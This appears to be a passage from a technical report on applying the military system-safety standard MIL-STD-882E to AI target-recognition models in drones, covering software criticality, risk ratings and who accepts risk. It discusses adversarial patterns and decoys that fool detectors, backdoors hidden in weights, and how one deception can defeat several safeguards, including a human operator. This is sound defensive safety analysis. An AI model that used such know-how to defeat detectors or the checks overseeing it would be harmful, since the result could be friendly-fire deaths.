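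If the drone fires at whatever the model labels as a launcher and nobody can stop it in time, the model is in category 1, so the index is 1.

**Firing unless a person stops it.** Although this system resembles category 2, category 1 describes it better if the operator has no source of information other than the model. The definition of category 2 assumes that fault detection will alert the control entity to the need for action. A deceived model runs normally and reports a launcher without producing a fault, so the operator has no reason to press the stop button. The index is 1 in either category.

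In the original example, the model advises an operator by labeling vehicles, and the operator decides whether to fire. Information behind a decision to kill is safety-critical, which points to category 3 and an index of 2. Category 4 would give an index of 3, but it covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a Navy paper, likewise treats category 3 as the safest category available to software that supplies such information when a failure could be Catastrophic.

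Category 3 also requires several redundant, independent safeguards, and this drone's only safeguard is the operator. No category fits that arrangement exactly, so a cautious team would choose category 2, which brings the index back to 1.

Only index 1 requires analysis of the code, which is the hardest part to do on a learned model, so a program has an incentive to argue for category 3. A reviewer should therefore ask what the redundant safeguards are.

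The Army may see the second and third uses first. Mutuel reported in 2024 that the safety office at the Aviation and Missile Command expected to review AI systems up to the level at which a person can override their decisions, but not systems that nobody can override.

### Index 1 work on learned weights

The standard devotes only a line to the work each index requires. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from a car safety standard, complains more broadly that 882E does little to define how analysis should vary with risk.

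More detail is available in the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). This guide turns the requirements into a list of tasks, which a program can tailor if the customer and developer agree. Five of the tasks apply only at index 1:

- Trace every safety function through the software to confirm that all paths lead to the desired outcome and that there is no unused code.
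- Verify that every variable and functional statement in safety-critical code has a predefined behavior.
- Walk through the safety-critical code in detail.
- Inspect the code for anything that could contribute to a fault.
- Write tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Engineers can do all of this for the code that runs a model, which is mostly multiplication, addition and simple comparisons. But the adversarial weakness is in the weights. A single weight has no predefined behavior, because a training algorithm set its value and its effect depends on all the other weights.

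Coverage tests could even be misleading. In many image-recognition networks, every picture passes through the same lines of code, so a handful of pictures can exercise nearly all of them. The tests could show full coverage for a model that a printed pattern fools six times in ten.

The guide also calls for reviewers to check for unintended functionality. This includes backdoors, but a reviewer reading a model's weights would see only numbers and would not recognize a backdoor from them.

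Testing every possible input is not a realistic substitute. A 32-by-32-pixel grayscale image with 256 possible values per pixel can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ forms. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a program probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for an AI function that could cause a Catastrophic mishap. They also record an unanswered question from the Navy's ordnance-safety office about what analysis of architecture, design or code means if even the developer has limited understanding of how the network works.

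Most of the standard's software analysis still makes sense for a learned model. Analysts can check whether the requirements specify how well the detector must perform under attack, and they can examine the architecture to see what a wrong label can trigger. They can treat the choice of network, the source of the training data and the defenses as the design. Code analysis is the exception. Its nearest equivalent for weights is formal verification, which is hard to apply to large models and would not cover a large printed pattern unless the proof allowed for changes of that kind.

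Aviation regulators and standards bodies face the same problem. The United Kingdom's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), finds that AI differs from traditional software especially in its low-level requirements and their verification, and that the resulting safety risks may be difficult to quantify. Slides from SAE International (2025) describe a draft civil aviation standard for machine learning that excludes functions at the two most critical assurance levels, A and B. MIL-STD-882E has no such limit, so a program can put a learned model in the most critical role if the right official accepts the risk.

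### Whether adversarial testing counts

Indexes 1, 2 and 3 require "in-depth safety-specific testing", which the standard does not define. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend tests showing that anomalous conditions cannot lead to the hazards identified in the hazard analysis. For indexes 1 and 2, they add tests of "off-nominal" conditions. The conditions they say a program must consider include out-of-range and invalid values, disallowed changes of state, startup after a failure, timing errors and corrupted messages.

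A picture of a friendly vehicle with a printed pattern beside it is a valid file with every pixel in range, so it falls outside the list. A program that tested only the listed items could finish testing without trying any adversarial patterns.

But the guide ties both kinds of test to the hazard analysis. If the analysts have recorded enemy patterns as a causal factor, testing against them is required. Adversarial testing therefore counts toward index 1, and whether it is compulsory depends largely on the hazard record. It does not replace code analysis, because the standard requires both.

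Under the guide, the developer should also validate simulations against actual hardware and data at indexes 1 and 2. The aerial-detection experiments by Woo and Lee show why this matters, since their simulation gave the wrong placement for the printed pattern. At indexes 1 to 3, the developer should fully retest any safety-significant function after an update. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so a program that retrains its detector against a newly published attack should repeat all the earlier tests as well as test the new pattern.

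### Skipped work and discovered weaknesses

Table VI of the standard assigns a risk level to work that a program has not done. Missing or incomplete index 1 tasks count as a High risk, index 2 tasks as Serious, index 3 tasks as Medium and index 4 tasks as Low. The program manager must then document a decision either to pay for the work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that the risk can be accepted at that level. Local rules can be stricter. At the Arnold test center, for example, the U.S. Air Force treats Serious software risks as High.

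Table VI has no entry for a weakness revealed by completed work. Suppose two programs plan the same index 1 tasks for the same detector, including trials with printed patterns. The first skips the trials and must record a High risk. The second runs them, and the patterns fool the detector in 18 of 30 attempts. Because the second program completed the trials, it has nothing to record for them under Table VI.

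The standard requires the second program to feed the findings into its risk management and to document the software's contribution to risk. But the mandatory text does not explain how to turn the finding into a risk level, so the team is likely to fall back on severity and probability, including a guess about the enemy. Using the drone's estimate from before the leak, the team would rate the risk Serious, which could be lower than the rating for the program that never looked for the weakness.

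This makes some sense because a known weakness is easier to manage than an unknown one. But the difference in rating would be hard to defend if it came entirely from an optimistic estimate of the attack rate.

If nobody can fully analyze learned weights as code, then under a strict reading of Table VI the index 1 work on a learned model is always incomplete, and the model's contribution to risk is always High. This would at least send the decision to a senior official. But a fragile model and a robust one would get the same rating, so the official would learn nothing about the weakness from the rating.

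A program could avoid the automatic High rating in several ways:

- It could argue that "code" means only the instructions that run the model. The standard does not rule this out, but the argument is weak because its definition of software includes data.
- It could add independent safeguards until the function qualifies for category 3, where the index is 2.
- It could seek formal approval for a tailored matrix with different tasks for learned models. Optional guidance in the standard advises that tailored tasks should meet or exceed the originals, so the program would have to show that its substitutes are at least as demanding as code analysis.

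A better way to bring a discovered weakness into the rating is to set a safety requirement for it in advance, such as a maximum success rate for specified attacks. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities treat a partly met or unmet safety requirement as a safety risk. The size of that risk depends on the severity, the other mitigations and how they combine, the system's ability to detect and recover from a failure, and the evidence from the required tasks. If a detector fails the requirement, the team then has a documented shortfall to rate, even if some of the tasks are incomplete.

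### Rating a defect by the safeguards that remain

An optional appendix to the standard contains a more direct method. Its Table B-I rates a software defect by how many independent safeguards still stand between the defect and a mishap. For a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the main criteria are:

| Safeguards left | Risk level |
|---|---|
| None | High |
| One independent interlock or human action | Serious |
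| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

An interlock is a feature that blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds. For the recognition model, the results would be:

- If the drone fires without intervention and has no other safeguard, the risk is High.
- If an operator can stop the shot, or has to approve it, one human action remains and the risk is Serious.
- If an independent second sensor must also agree, the risk is Medium.
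- If a third safeguard blocks fire near the reported positions of friendly vehicles, the risk is Low.

The method does not use an attack rate, so a leak would not change the result unless it helped the enemy defeat one of the safeguards. The method is crude in other respects. It counts an operator who approves half of all false targets as a full safeguard. It also gives the same rating whether the operator can only stop a shot or has to approve it, although a distracted operator prevents the shot only if approval is required.

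A Low rating for a fatal mishap also conflicts with the main risk matrix, which rates any such mishap Medium or higher. The two are compatible if Table B-I rates only the software's contribution to the risk. The overall rating should stay at Medium or above, because the matrix is mandatory and takes priority over the non-mandatory appendix containing Table B-I.

The table applies to a "software implementation or software design defect". If the detector's design lets a sticker make it identify a friendly truck as a target, it is reasonable to call this a design defect even if no one knows how to remove it. A developer could object that the detector works as designed and that every comparable model can be fooled, but this shows only that the flaw is common.

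#### Is an attack a "credible off-nominal" condition?

The table covers defects that occur "during normal or credible off-nominal operations or tests". The standard defines neither "credible" nor "off-nominal". If "credible" means reasonably likely to arise by chance, most attacks do not qualify, because a pattern optimized to fool a particular detector will not form by chance, and a backdoor trigger may never appear unless someone puts it there.

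That reading suits equipment that fails by accident better than it suits a weapon. Enemy deception is part of a weapon's ordinary working environment, so it could even count as normal operation. The word "tests" also matters, because if the program's own testers have fooled the detector outdoors with materials an enemy could obtain, the defect has already occurred in a test, and it is hard to call the condition incredible.

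The answer is less clear for an attack that has worked only in simulation, or that requires the exact weights of a secret model. A team could reasonably leave such an attack out of the rating at first and reconsider if someone demonstrates it physically. But deciding whether an attack is "credible" then requires some of the judgment about the enemy that the table otherwise avoids. The team should record why it considered an attack credible or not.

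### One deception against several safeguards

Under Table B-I, only independent safeguards count. Engineers usually test independence by asking whether one fault could disable two safeguards, such as a power failure that shuts down both sensors. For an adversarial weakness, they also have to ask whether one deception could get past both safeguards while they are working normally.

The example in which a second sensor cut the attack's success rate from 0.6 to 0.06 relied on an unstated assumption of independence, namely that the second sensor would wrongly confirm one false target in ten, whatever had fooled the first.

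Suppose the second sensor is a thermal camera, and the enemy replaces the printed pattern with a heated panel that fools both sensors. The thermal camera now confirms eight in ten of the first sensor's errors. The operator sees that the two sensors agree and approves nine in ten of the resulting targets. These rates are invented, like the others for the drone.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of a fatal strike per attack |
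|---|---|---|
| Camera and operator | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Second sensor added, errors independent | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Second sensor added, one deception fools both | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.43 |

In the last case, the second sensor makes the drone more dangerous because its false agreement persuades the operator. A team that only counted safeguards would have rated the risk Medium, but the table gives High if neither the sensor nor the operator is an independent check on this deception.

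Safeguards can lose their independence. Two models trained on similar data may share a weakness, since attacks often transfer between models. The appendix suggests considering "N-version design", in which developers build several versions of the same function, but this protects less against deception if one pattern fools every version. An operator who sees only the model's label, or a blurred image with a box around the supposed launcher, mostly repeats the model's judgment.

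Unrelated safeguards rarely fail at the same time by accident, but an enemy can cause this by attacking them together. A decoy with the right shape, heat and radar reflection, for example, may deceive three unrelated sensors.

People can be a strong safeguard against some attacks. A printed pattern that a model classifies as a launcher may look like colored noise to an operator who has a clear view of the original image and time to study it. The same operator may not recognize a realistic dummy launcher as a fake. The number of effective safeguards therefore depends on the attack, and a single count for the whole system may be misleading.

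Nagy and Sivapragasam note that in many applications, the AI may be the only system that reviews the data and makes decisions based on it, which makes category 3 hard to reach. No public trial appears to have measured how often one deception defeats several safeguards in a weapon. A program could measure this by running each attack against the complete chain of sensors, software and operators. Testing each part separately and multiplying the results would hide these joint failures.

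A fault tree, a diagram that shows how combinations of failures lead to a mishap, can also hide the risk that an enemy will fool more than one model. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities advise setting the failure probability of software to 1 in a fault tree, so that the analysis shows how far the system depends on the software. This is useful for a single model. But if the second sensor also uses a learned model, keeping its failure probability at 0.1 assumes that the enemy will fool only one of them. Analysts should set both probabilities to 1, which leaves only the operator to prevent the mishap in the example.

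### Navy and Army adaptations

The Navy's ordnance-safety office funded the work by Nagy and Sivapragasam, who wrote that no guidance existed on system-safety analysis of AI functions. They made six recommendations, three for the analysis that identifies safety-critical functions and three for the later analysis of subsystems.

1. Score each safety-significant function to see whether it needs special treatment. It gets one point if its algorithm relies on approximations such as simulated data, and one if its training data are only a sample of what it could encounter. Any score above zero qualifies.
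2. Ask whether ordinary software could do the job instead.
3. Justify the function's autonomy, and document whether a person or conventional technology could check it.
4. Record the hazards of each AI subsystem in a table much like the one for other software.
5. Ask how corrupted data at the model's interfaces would affect it, and whether training has prepared it for this.
6. Examine where the training data come from and how well they represent real use.

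They developed these recommendations using a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. An image-recognition network trained on synthetic pictures guides each robot on the final approach and must also avoid people who try to steal the package. The team noted that theft would traditionally be a security issue, but treated it as a safety concern so that they could investigate the network. Their decision is a useful precedent for including deliberate interference in a hazard analysis.

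The paper contains no evidence that the recommendations reduce mishaps. The team had finished analyzing the design of the AI functions but was still building the system. The paper's worked example of a subsystem analysis concerned a simple classifier in the mission planner, not the image-recognition network. The questions about corrupted data mainly address missing or degraded inputs and would need extending to cover inputs that an enemy has optimized.

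The main strategy is to reduce the AI's control until it reaches category 3. This is sensible if the added checks are independent. Otherwise, the new category exempts the program from code analysis even though the same deception still works. According to slides from the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2021), expectations for an AI system need to define a likelihood of success. This brings back a probability, which the software rule was meant to avoid relying on, but testers can at least measure how often a detector succeeds under stated conditions.

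The Army's approach starts from the whole operation. Mutuel recommends supplementing existing methods with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which covers unsafe commands as well as failed parts. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each process, identify the commands that would be unsafe, and work out how each could arise. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

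This analysis suits deception well. For the drone, the unsafe command is an order to fire while a friendly vehicle is in view. A printed pattern could cause that order even though every component works as built. The analysis can also trace the deception's effects on the second sensor and the operator, which might reveal a loss of independence that separate analyses would miss.

The safety office tried the method on a group of planned Army aircraft and associated systems. Mutuel reports that it revealed missing interfaces and generated test cases that combined several disciplines, but gives no results for adversarial attacks. The method produces requirements and tests, not a criticality index or a risk level, so a program would still need the 882E tables. Mutuel calls it a possible approach but "not a complete solution".

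The office had also begun to revise its own software-safety regulation for AI. The processes under review include setting the level of rigor, judging the software's control authority and determining its contribution to system risk. Those processes are the right place to address adversarial weaknesses, but the presentation does not contain the new criteria. Outside these two offices, Devoid and Middendorf also argue in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that AI components need a specialized safety process.

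The handbook that 882E recommends for software analysis, the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), is older than the standard, and no AI supplement appears to be public. GlobalSpec's catalog still lists the 2010 edition as the most current. The department's system-safety web page lists only that handbook, but also describes developing system safety for AI as "imperative". For now, a program that wants specific index 1 tasks for learned weights must write them itself and put them in the contract.

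## Who may accept the risk

The component acquisition executive accepts High risks, an official at the program executive officer level accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low ones. They always do so before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. For a residual weakness, a guess about the enemy can therefore determine whether the decision belongs to a senior official or to the program manager, who has to deliver the program on time.

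### The source of the ranks

MIL-STD-882E does not name the officials who may accept the risk. The 2012 text refers the reader to DoD Instruction 5000.02, which governs how the department buys its equipment. According to the scope paragraph in GlobalSpec's catalog, Change 1 refers instead to whichever instruction in the 5000 series applies.

The ranks have stayed the same, but the instruction that contains them has changed. Slides from NDIA quote them from an early version of 5000.02, and a later NDIA briefing (2015) quotes them from Enclosure 3 of the January 2015 version. The Department of Defense issued a new 5000.02 in January 2020 and renumbered the old one 5000.02T. It then removed parts of the old text as it canceled them or moved them to new instructions, as AcqNotes' *DoD Instruction 5000.02* explains. The department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), or DoDI 5000.88, replaced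 Enclosure 3 in November 2020.

DoDI 5000.88 assigns acceptance of high risks to the component acquisition executive or the defense acquisition executive, who oversees acquisition for the whole department. Officials at the program executive officer level accept serious risks, and the program manager accepts medium and low risks. In a joint program, the officials of the lead military department or agency accept the risks. In 2015 the program manager also documented the acceptances, but now the lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, does so.

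This version still appears to be in force. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) lists DoDI 5000.88 without any amendment in its official *DoW Instructions*, which includes other instructions dated as late as 31 August 2026.

Department policy sets the ranks required to accept risk, so the department could change them without asking Congress. DoDI 5000.88 also allows tailoring for each acquisition pathway, the route a program takes from idea to fielding. A contract that cites only the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E refers to an instruction whose engineering enclosure has since been removed, but this probably matters little, because DoDI 5000.88 binds government officials whatever the contract cites.

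### Acquisition officials and user representatives

All of these officials work in acquisition, and none of them is the commander who will use the system in war. The Department of the Air Force (2020) gives a reason for this kind of arrangement in its service-wide safety instruction, which requires whoever decides on a risk to be able to direct and fund a remedy as well as accept the risk. Unlike a battalion commander, an acquisition executive can pay for a second sensor on the drone or delay its fielding. But the commander may know more about the enemy, and can reduce the danger by keeping the drone away from friendly vehicles.

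Users take part in risk acceptance through the user representative. The Department of Defense requires this representative to be involved throughout the system's life and to concur formally before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the representative must also be a peer of the accepting official. A High risk therefore needs the agreement of someone equivalent to the component acquisition executive. A junior officer's approval would not be enough, even if that officer knew the drone well. The rules on acceptance contain no procedure for overriding a refusal, so a program that was refused would have to reduce the risk, restrict how units use the system, or change the representative's mind.

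For fielding, the representative is the command or agency that formally represents the system's users. For a test or demonstration, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk.

That difference matters for friendly fire. In the drone example, the users fly the drone, but the people in danger are the crew of a ground vehicle, who may belong to another service. The crew's own command would have to concur in a test that endangered them, but when the drone is used in combat, the representative of its users concurs instead, and vehicle crews may have no say. Civilians near a target have no representative in the process.

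The Air Force instruction partly fills this gap. The decision package must summarize the views of other organizations whose people or equipment could suffer significant losses. If the hazard raises the risk for one of them, a different official may have to decide on a second assessment. Loss estimates must also include deaths and injuries among uninvolved people. An Air Force program would therefore have to consider both the Army crew and the passengers on the bus, although neither group could veto the decision.

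### Acceptance for a single event

Event risk applies to one configuration of a system during one event, so a program may need its first signed acceptance of a weakness's risk long before the system is used in combat.

Suppose testers want to find out how often the printed pattern makes the drone fire. They clear the range of people and put the pattern beside an uncrewed vehicle carrying instruments, worth $200,000 in all, which they would prefer not to lose. The testers supply the attack, so the attempt rate is 1. With the earlier rates for the model and the operator, the drone has a 0.3 chance of hitting the vehicle. The mishap's severity is Marginal and its probability is Frequent, so the risk is Serious and the program manager cannot approve the test alone. If the testers use a scrap vehicle worth $50,000, the severity falls to Negligible and the risk to Medium, and the program manager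 can approve the test alone.

| Event | Possible mishap | Rating | Risk level | Accepting official | Formal user concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with instrumented vehicle | Loss of $200,000 | Marginal, Frequent | Serious | Portfolio acquisition executive | Command responsible for the vehicle and range |
| Test with scrap vehicle | Loss of $50,000 | Negligible, Frequent | Medium | Program manager | None |
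| Fielding, before the leak | Death of a friendly crew | Catastrophic, Remote | Serious | Portfolio acquisition executive | Command representing the drone's users |
| Fielding, after the leak | Death of a friendly crew | Catastrophic, Probable | High | Component acquisition executive | Same command, at a higher rank |

The official who accepts the risk of the first test must be as senior as the one who accepts the risk of fielding the drone before the leak, even though the test endangers nobody. This requirement could discourage a program from measuring the weakness properly, but the team can usually avoid the problem by choosing cheaper targets. Accepting the risk of a test does not permit fielding the drone, which is a separate event with its own risk.

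Each acceptance should identify the exact version of the AI model. A drone type and a software release number may be too vague if the program can replace the model's weights without changing the rest of the software. An investigator could not then tell which version the official had accepted.

### Model updates and newly published attacks

A retrained model has different weights, which are part of the software, so it is a new configuration that the old acceptance does not strictly cover. It is less clear whether someone has to sign again, because that depends on what counts as fielding, which MIL-STD-882E defines as placing a system into operational use. If sending a new model to drones already in service counts, every update needs a new acceptance. If fielding happens only once, when the drones enter service, an update needs one only when it changes the risk.

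On that second reading, the standard contains two tests that don't quite match. The paragraph on acceptance requires officials to accept a revised risk when data from the field or other sources show that the risk is higher or lower than previously recognized. The paragraph on managing risk after fielding requires a new acceptance when a known hazard proves to have a higher risk *level*.

The difference matters most for a newly published attack, which leaves the configuration unchanged. For example, researchers might publish a pattern that fools a similar detector, and the program's own trials might show that it works on the drone 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the old one. If the attempt rate stays at 0.001, the probability of a fatal strike rises from 0.0003 to 0.00045 per engagement. The risk level remains Serious, so a new acceptance is required only under the first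 test. If intelligence staff also expect publication to make attempts ten times as frequent, the probability becomes 0.0045, which is Occasional. The risk level is then High, and the component acquisition executive has to decide under both tests.

The first test is safer to use because it is part of the rule on acceptance itself, and because a risk could grow several hundredfold and still be rated Remote. But a paper about someone else's detector does not show that this drone has become more dangerous. The program has to run trials to find out, and without them the manager has no revised risk to report.

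In the Air Force, a new defense may reopen a risk acceptance decision more readily than a new attack. The Department of the Air Force advises programs to treat a safety risk assessment as invalid if a mishap or a history of events shows that its assumptions or data were significantly wrong. A research paper describing an attack is not obviously an "event". The department gives the same advice when technology provides a viable new mitigation, and a paper describing a workable defense could easily qualify. A program that accepted the drone's weakness because no affordable remedy existed should therefore revisit that decision when one appears.

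The Department of Defense's rules on acceptance set no deadline for a new signature and do not require units to stop using the system while they wait for one. Under the Air Force instruction, if an official accepts a risk for the life of a system, the assessment must state when the program will redo it, and the program must have a way to tell the official's successors about the accepted risk.

A program that retrains its model every month will struggle to obtain two senior signatures each time. It could ask the official to accept a range of models in advance, such as every version that attackers fool in no more than an agreed share of trials. Those trials would need to include new adversarial patterns as well as old ones. The standard neither provides for nor forbids such advance acceptance.

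### The 2026 reforms

The Air Force officials who accept Serious risks have a new title and wider powers. On 4 July 2026, the service redesignated all its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives. AFACPO treats the two titles as synonymous in its model of the Air Force's modernization process until policy changes. DoDI 5000.88 still uses the old title, but its phrase "program executive officer-level" is broad enough to cover the new one.

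The memorandum that changed the title also gave these executives authority over major decisions for most of their programs, including whether a program may enter its next phase. The exceptions are special-interest programs, some of the largest programs, and those under a separate manager for critical major weapon systems. AFACPO's summary does not mention any transfer of the authority to accept High risks, so that authority presumably stays with the component acquisition executive.

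An executive who holds both powers can refuse to let the drone program proceed until it adds a second sensor. This fits the Air Force's principle that whoever accepts a risk should be able to order a remedy. But the same executive is accountable for the portfolio's results, and a safety problem that delays fielding will count against them. The Department of War explicitly presses for speed in its memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, which ties credible deterrence to fielding new technology faster. The memorandum is about requirements and does not relax the rule on risk acceptance, but it may affect how willing officials are to delay a program over an attack that nobody has yet seen.

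Programs on faster acquisition pathways still need the designated officials' signatures to accept risks. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023), a supplement to the service-wide instruction, covers programs on the middle tier (rapid) and software acquisition pathways. If such a program has a Serious or High risk, its manager must give the risk assessment to the manager of the overall system before the designated official signs. If a drone's recognition model is developed separately, this should ensure that the drone's manager at least learns of the model's weakness.

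The reforms also affect the definition of the user representative. For fielding, MIL-STD-882E defines it as the command or agency designated through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process the military used to set requirements for new equipment. DoDI 5000.88 adopts that definition, but the military has now replaced JCIDS. Under the new process, a joint council no longer validates requirements that come from a single service, according to the summary in AFACPO's *Manual for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) applies until the service finishes rewriting its instructions.

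The process that designated user representatives no longer exists, so a literal reading of the definition would leave a new program unable to obtain one for fielding. Nobody is likely to apply it that strictly, and the natural successor is the command that states the requirement under the new process. The Air Force's safety instruction already gives the lead command's user representative a seat on each program's system safety group, which reviews hazards and mitigations. A program could still avoid a dispute by naming its representative in the safety approach it documents in step 1, before it needs anyone's concurrence.

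### Local rules that move the signature

Local rules can send the same hazard to a different official. The Department of the Air Force's supplement for the Arnold test center keeps all acceptances within the center:

| Risk level in MIL-STD-882E | Arnold's label | Official under DoDI 5000.88 | Official at Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Component acquisition executive | Commander of the center |
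| Serious | Medium | Portfolio acquisition executive | Group or division commander or director |
| Medium | Low | Program manager | Squadron commander or director |
| Low | Low | Program manager | Squadron commander or director |

Arnold can accept a risk without consulting anyone outside the center. For a High risk, it notifies two higher safety offices within five working days of accepting it. The rules apply to Arnold's personnel and mainly concern the center's own facilities and tests, so they would not let its commander accept the risk of fielding a drone fleet. For hazards the rules do cover, local commanders accept the risk instead of acquisition officials. If a test at Arnold endangers only the center's own people and equipment, Arnold would also be the natural user representative, so the same command would both accept the risk and concur.

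The labels could mislead someone comparing records from different organizations. A fatal mishap rated Improbable is a Medium risk under MIL-STD-882E but a Low risk at Arnold.

Arnold's rules are clearer than the standard about when officials must accept a risk again. They must do so whenever someone modifies the system, which presumably includes retraining a model. The center also reviews High risks every year, Serious ones every two years, and the rest every three years, even if nothing has changed. A review every three years is better than none, but three years is a long time for an adversarial weakness because researchers can find better attacks quickly.

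Local rules can also move a decision upward. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center offers its programs numerical thresholds that are mostly far stricter than the examples in the standard's appendix. They apply per flight hour, sortie or use:

| Probability level | Appendix to MIL-STD-882E | Life Cycle Management Center | Risk level if Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10⁻¹ or more | 10⁻³ or more | High |
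| Probable | 10⁻² to just under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ to just under 10⁻³ | High |
| Occasional | 10⁻³ to just under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ | High |
| Remote | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | Serious |
| Improbable | Under 10⁻⁶ | Under 10⁻⁶ | Medium |

If each engagement counts as one use, the drone's pre-leak probability of 0.0003 is Remote under the appendix but Probable under the center's thresholds. This raises the risk from Serious to High, so the decision passes to the component acquisition executive. But the boundary between Serious and Medium stays at one in a million, so the center's stricter thresholds don't make it harder for a program manager to accept a fatal risk without going to a higher official.

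A component and the platform that carries it can also have different ratings. In the center's example, an engine fault is a Serious risk for the engine but only a Medium risk for an aircraft with several engines. By analogy, a weakness could be Serious for a recognition model but Medium for a drone with independent checks on the model's output. The analogy holds only if the deception that fools the model does not also defeat those checks. When two offices disagree about which rating applies, the center's system-safety office decides.

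### The incentive to rate a fatal risk as Medium

Rating a Catastrophic mishap as Improbable instead of Remote lowers the risk from Serious to Medium, and far fewer people then have to examine the decision. For a program under the Life Cycle Management Center, the main consequences are:

| Requirement | Medium risk | Serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting official | Program manager | Portfolio acquisition executive |
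| Formal concurrence by a user representative | Not required | Required |
| Review by the center's system-safety office before the package leaves the center | Not required | Required |
| Coordination with a munitions safety board, if the system carries or connects to weapons | Not required | Required |
| Tracking in the center's central risk database | Not required | Required |
| Discussion of the risk at program reviews and fielding decisions | Not required | Required |

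A manager under pressure to field the drone therefore has a reason to prefer "Improbable", and can justify it by assuming a low attack rate. A failure rate below one in a million for an engine part needs some support from tests or experience, but for a deception that no enemy has yet tried, the team can point to a record with no attacks and describe the mishap as so unlikely that it may never happen. For the drone, that rating assumes that an enemy attempts the deception in fewer than about one engagement in 300,000. Few intelligence officers would defend that assumption for a war against a capable army, but a reader cannot see it from the word "Improbable" alone.

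Choosing a small unit of exposure has the same effect. Suppose the drone's model examines 1,000 images in each engagement. A probability of 0.0003 per engagement becomes 0.0000003 per image, which is Improbable. The risk falls from Serious to Medium and the program manager can accept it, although the number of deaths stays the same. Under Arnold's rules, a probability is meaningless without a stated exposure period, but a team can still choose a convenient one.

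No public evidence shows how often managers underrate risks for these reasons, and some incentives encourage higher ratings. A program manager who accepts a risk alone will be the obvious person to blame if the drone kills a friendly crew. A careful manager might prefer a Serious rating because it brings in a senior official and the users, who then share responsibility. The Life Cycle Management Center expressly allows managers to send a risk to a higher official regardless of the numbers. Managers can treat a Medium risk as Serious this way, but they need the agreement of the portfolio acquisition executive to raise a Serious risk to High.

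### Checks on the rating

Most of the formal safeguards apply only to risks rated Serious or High. The center's tracking database shows higher safety offices which of these risks senior officials have accepted, which helps the offices follow up, but a risk that a program has wrongly rated Medium would not appear there. The Air Force's Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board would be a natural place to question a weakness in an armed drone, but the center requires coordination with the board only for Serious and High risks.

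Joint weapon reviews could provide a more independent check. The Department of War lists an August 2023 instruction, DoDI 5000.69, on joint service safety reviews of weapons and laser systems. Reviewers from several services have less reason to protect one program's schedule. If they saw many programs with AI detectors, they could also notice that one team rated a fatal deception as Improbable while others rated similar ones as Remote. But they would look for such differences only if the program's hazard analysis mentioned deception.

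Other checks apply before anyone settles on a risk level:

- **Safety engineers outside the manager's control.** The Life Cycle Management Center assigns some of its own system-safety engineers to important programs. They report to the center's safety office and not to the program manager, so they can challenge a rating at less risk to their careers.
- **The system safety group.** Under the Department of the Air Force's instruction, its members include the lead command's safety office, test agencies and the user representative. Its agenda must cover hazards with no mitigation plan or an unfinished one, whatever their risk level.
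- **Independent technical reviewers.** DoDI 5000.88 requires component acquisition executives to use review teams that are free of influence from the program office. The teams report directly to the executive on critical issues that threaten the program or mission. An adversarial weakness in an armed drone could qualify, though the requirement is not specific to safety.

The user representative also takes part in the process for Medium risks, but has no formal power to block an acceptance. A representative who disagrees with an Improbable rating can object in the system safety group and, if that fails, take the matter to their own commander. This works only if the program has told the representative about the weakness and explained the assumed attack rate.

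When Air Force policy calls for a safety office to review an assessment, the reviewers must check the calculations, question the data, and test whether the assumptions are reasonable. They may also compare the risk with others that officials have accepted, though this will be difficult for adversarial weaknesses until more programs have recorded them. Reviewers can still ask how often the enemy would have to attack to make the risk Serious, and who on the intelligence staff agreed that attacks would be rarer than that.

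The Air Force instruction also describes another way to choose the official. It criticizes choosing by risk level, as acquisition programs and MIL-STD-882E do, because risk levels do not reflect how much exposure the official is accepting. It prefers choosing by projected losses, which are the expected loss per event multiplied by the number of events. For example, it suggests that a wing commander could accept projected losses of up to $100 million a year, the commander of a major command up to $1 billion, and the Secretary of the Air Force anything higher.

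Suppose the drone fleet carries out 5,000 engagements a year, and each fatal strike counts as a loss of $40 million. Before the leak, the program can expect 1.5 fatal strikes a year (0.0003 × 5,000), or $60 million in losses. After the leak, it can expect 300 strikes, or $12 billion. A manager who wants to keep the decision can no longer do so by calculating the risk per image instead of per engagement. If each engagement is divided into 1,000 images, the risk per image is lower, but there are 1,000 times as many images, so the projected loss stays the same.

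The method does not correct an optimistic attack rate. If the rate is 100 times too low, the projected loss is too. The example thresholds are also lenient in this case. A wing commander could accept a projected loss of $60 million a year, or about three friendly crews killed every two years, while the same risk would go to a portfolio acquisition executive under DoDI 5000.88. The two methods work best together, with the risk level setting the minimum rank of the accepting official and the projected losses showing that official how many deaths to expect.

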